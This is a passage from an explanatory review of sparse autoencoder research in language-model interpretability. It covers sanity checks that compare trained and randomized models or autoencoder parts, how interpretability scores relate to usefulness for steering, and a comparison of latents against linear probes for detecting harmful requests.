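Here *r*_t is token *t*'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models it stayed low. High entropy is informative only together with a high interpretability score, because the meaningless control also had high entropy throughout.

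Other experiments did find differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap was also larger in the smallest Pythia models than in the larger ones. In another experiment, autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because words are sparse and meaningful before any model processes them.

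They don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. A random network may perform a simple computation, such as passing on which token it received, and a latent for that token describes the computation correctly. In that case the score correctly reflects that the latent is interpretable, but it isn't evidence that training produced the latent.

Heap and colleagues didn't run an intruder test, but one probably wouldn't have done better, because latents for single tokens are the easiest for a judge to recognize.

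### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They first tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each data point from about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 latents and were set to use 20 at a time.

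They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. They counted a true direction as found if some latent's direction was close to it. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.71. But TopK found 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three found only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them very common.

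When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent. BatchTopK found just three of the 3,200, with an explained variance of about 0.67. With so many directions in so few dimensions, quite different sets of directions can apparently reproduce the data fairly well. (The artificial features have no meaning, so this experiment can't test interpretability.)

For the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

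- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are learned.

An ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.60 for the frozen encoder and 0.58 for the frozen decoder.

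To measure interpretability, GPT-4o mini explained 200 latents and scored them by detection on 100 texts each. Half of the texts activated the latent, so guessing would score about 0.5. In the paper's main comparison, detection accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They were also close on predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact in the model's output without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

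The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can move the latents a long way toward meaningful directions.

More importantly, the interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder versions have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison. It did much worse, with only about 30 percent of latents scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for random weights with a learned threshold, but the drop shows that the score reflects a good part of what an encoder learns.

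The decoder results are stronger evidence against the idea that interpretable latents must be the model's own features. If many different sets of directions lead to equally clear latents, a high score can't show which set, if any, the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation methods, not autoencoders in general. They recommend comparing any new type of autoencoder with these restricted versions.

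### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

Researchers want interpretable latents partly for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. For example, strengthening a latent for cake should make the model mention cake. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents were better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five types of autoencoder and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 latents.

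Interpretability was the explanation-based score from SAEBench. For steering, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (*C*), followed the user's instruction (*I*) and was fluent (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a model that ignores the concept scores 0 even if its text is fluent. Average scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three language models.

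Across all 90 autoencoders, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering was 0.30. This means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. The relation depended strongly on sparsity:

| Active latents per token (approximate) | τ with all sampled latents | τ with latents selected for steering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
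| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 autoencoders | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each of the first six rows covers only 15 autoencoders, so the individual values are very uncertain. Only 0.54 is clearly further from zero than chance would explain.

For the last column, Wang and colleagues looked for latents that affect the model's output. They strengthened one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Steering with the latents that had the largest effects raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40, but the relation with interpretability almost disappeared.

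Two details make these numbers hard to interpret. First, the concept that the steered text had to contain came from the latent's written explanation, so a bad explanation would lower both the interpretability score and the steering score. This may account for some of the 0.30. Second, the steering scores in the last column come from selected latents, but the interpretability score is still the average for the whole autoencoder. The near-zero value therefore doesn't show that the interpretability of the selected latents is irrelevant to steering.

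Quirke and colleagues measured the importance of latents without relying on a written concept. They sorted the latents into groups by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and switched off one group at a time. Most groups had nearly the same effect on the language model's predictions. Only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger effect.

Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoder latents were useful for a safety task, detecting harmful requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labeled examples, was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests not seen in training. A classifier limited to one latent failed to fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, it fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds of requests. The team decided to give research on improving autoencoders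 a lower priority.

However, being able to interpret the latents did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks rather than harm, and only the harmless examples contained questions.

Supporters of autoencoders mostly defend this kind of use. Wang and colleagues still expect written explanations to be valuable for filtering data or creating new examples, and object only to using interpretability scores to choose an autoencoder for steering. In the comments on the DeepMind post, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a vague and approximate understanding of a model should be useful. Marks's example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on gender. Someone who can recognize the latents related to gender can remove them without examples labeled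 by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had first seemed.
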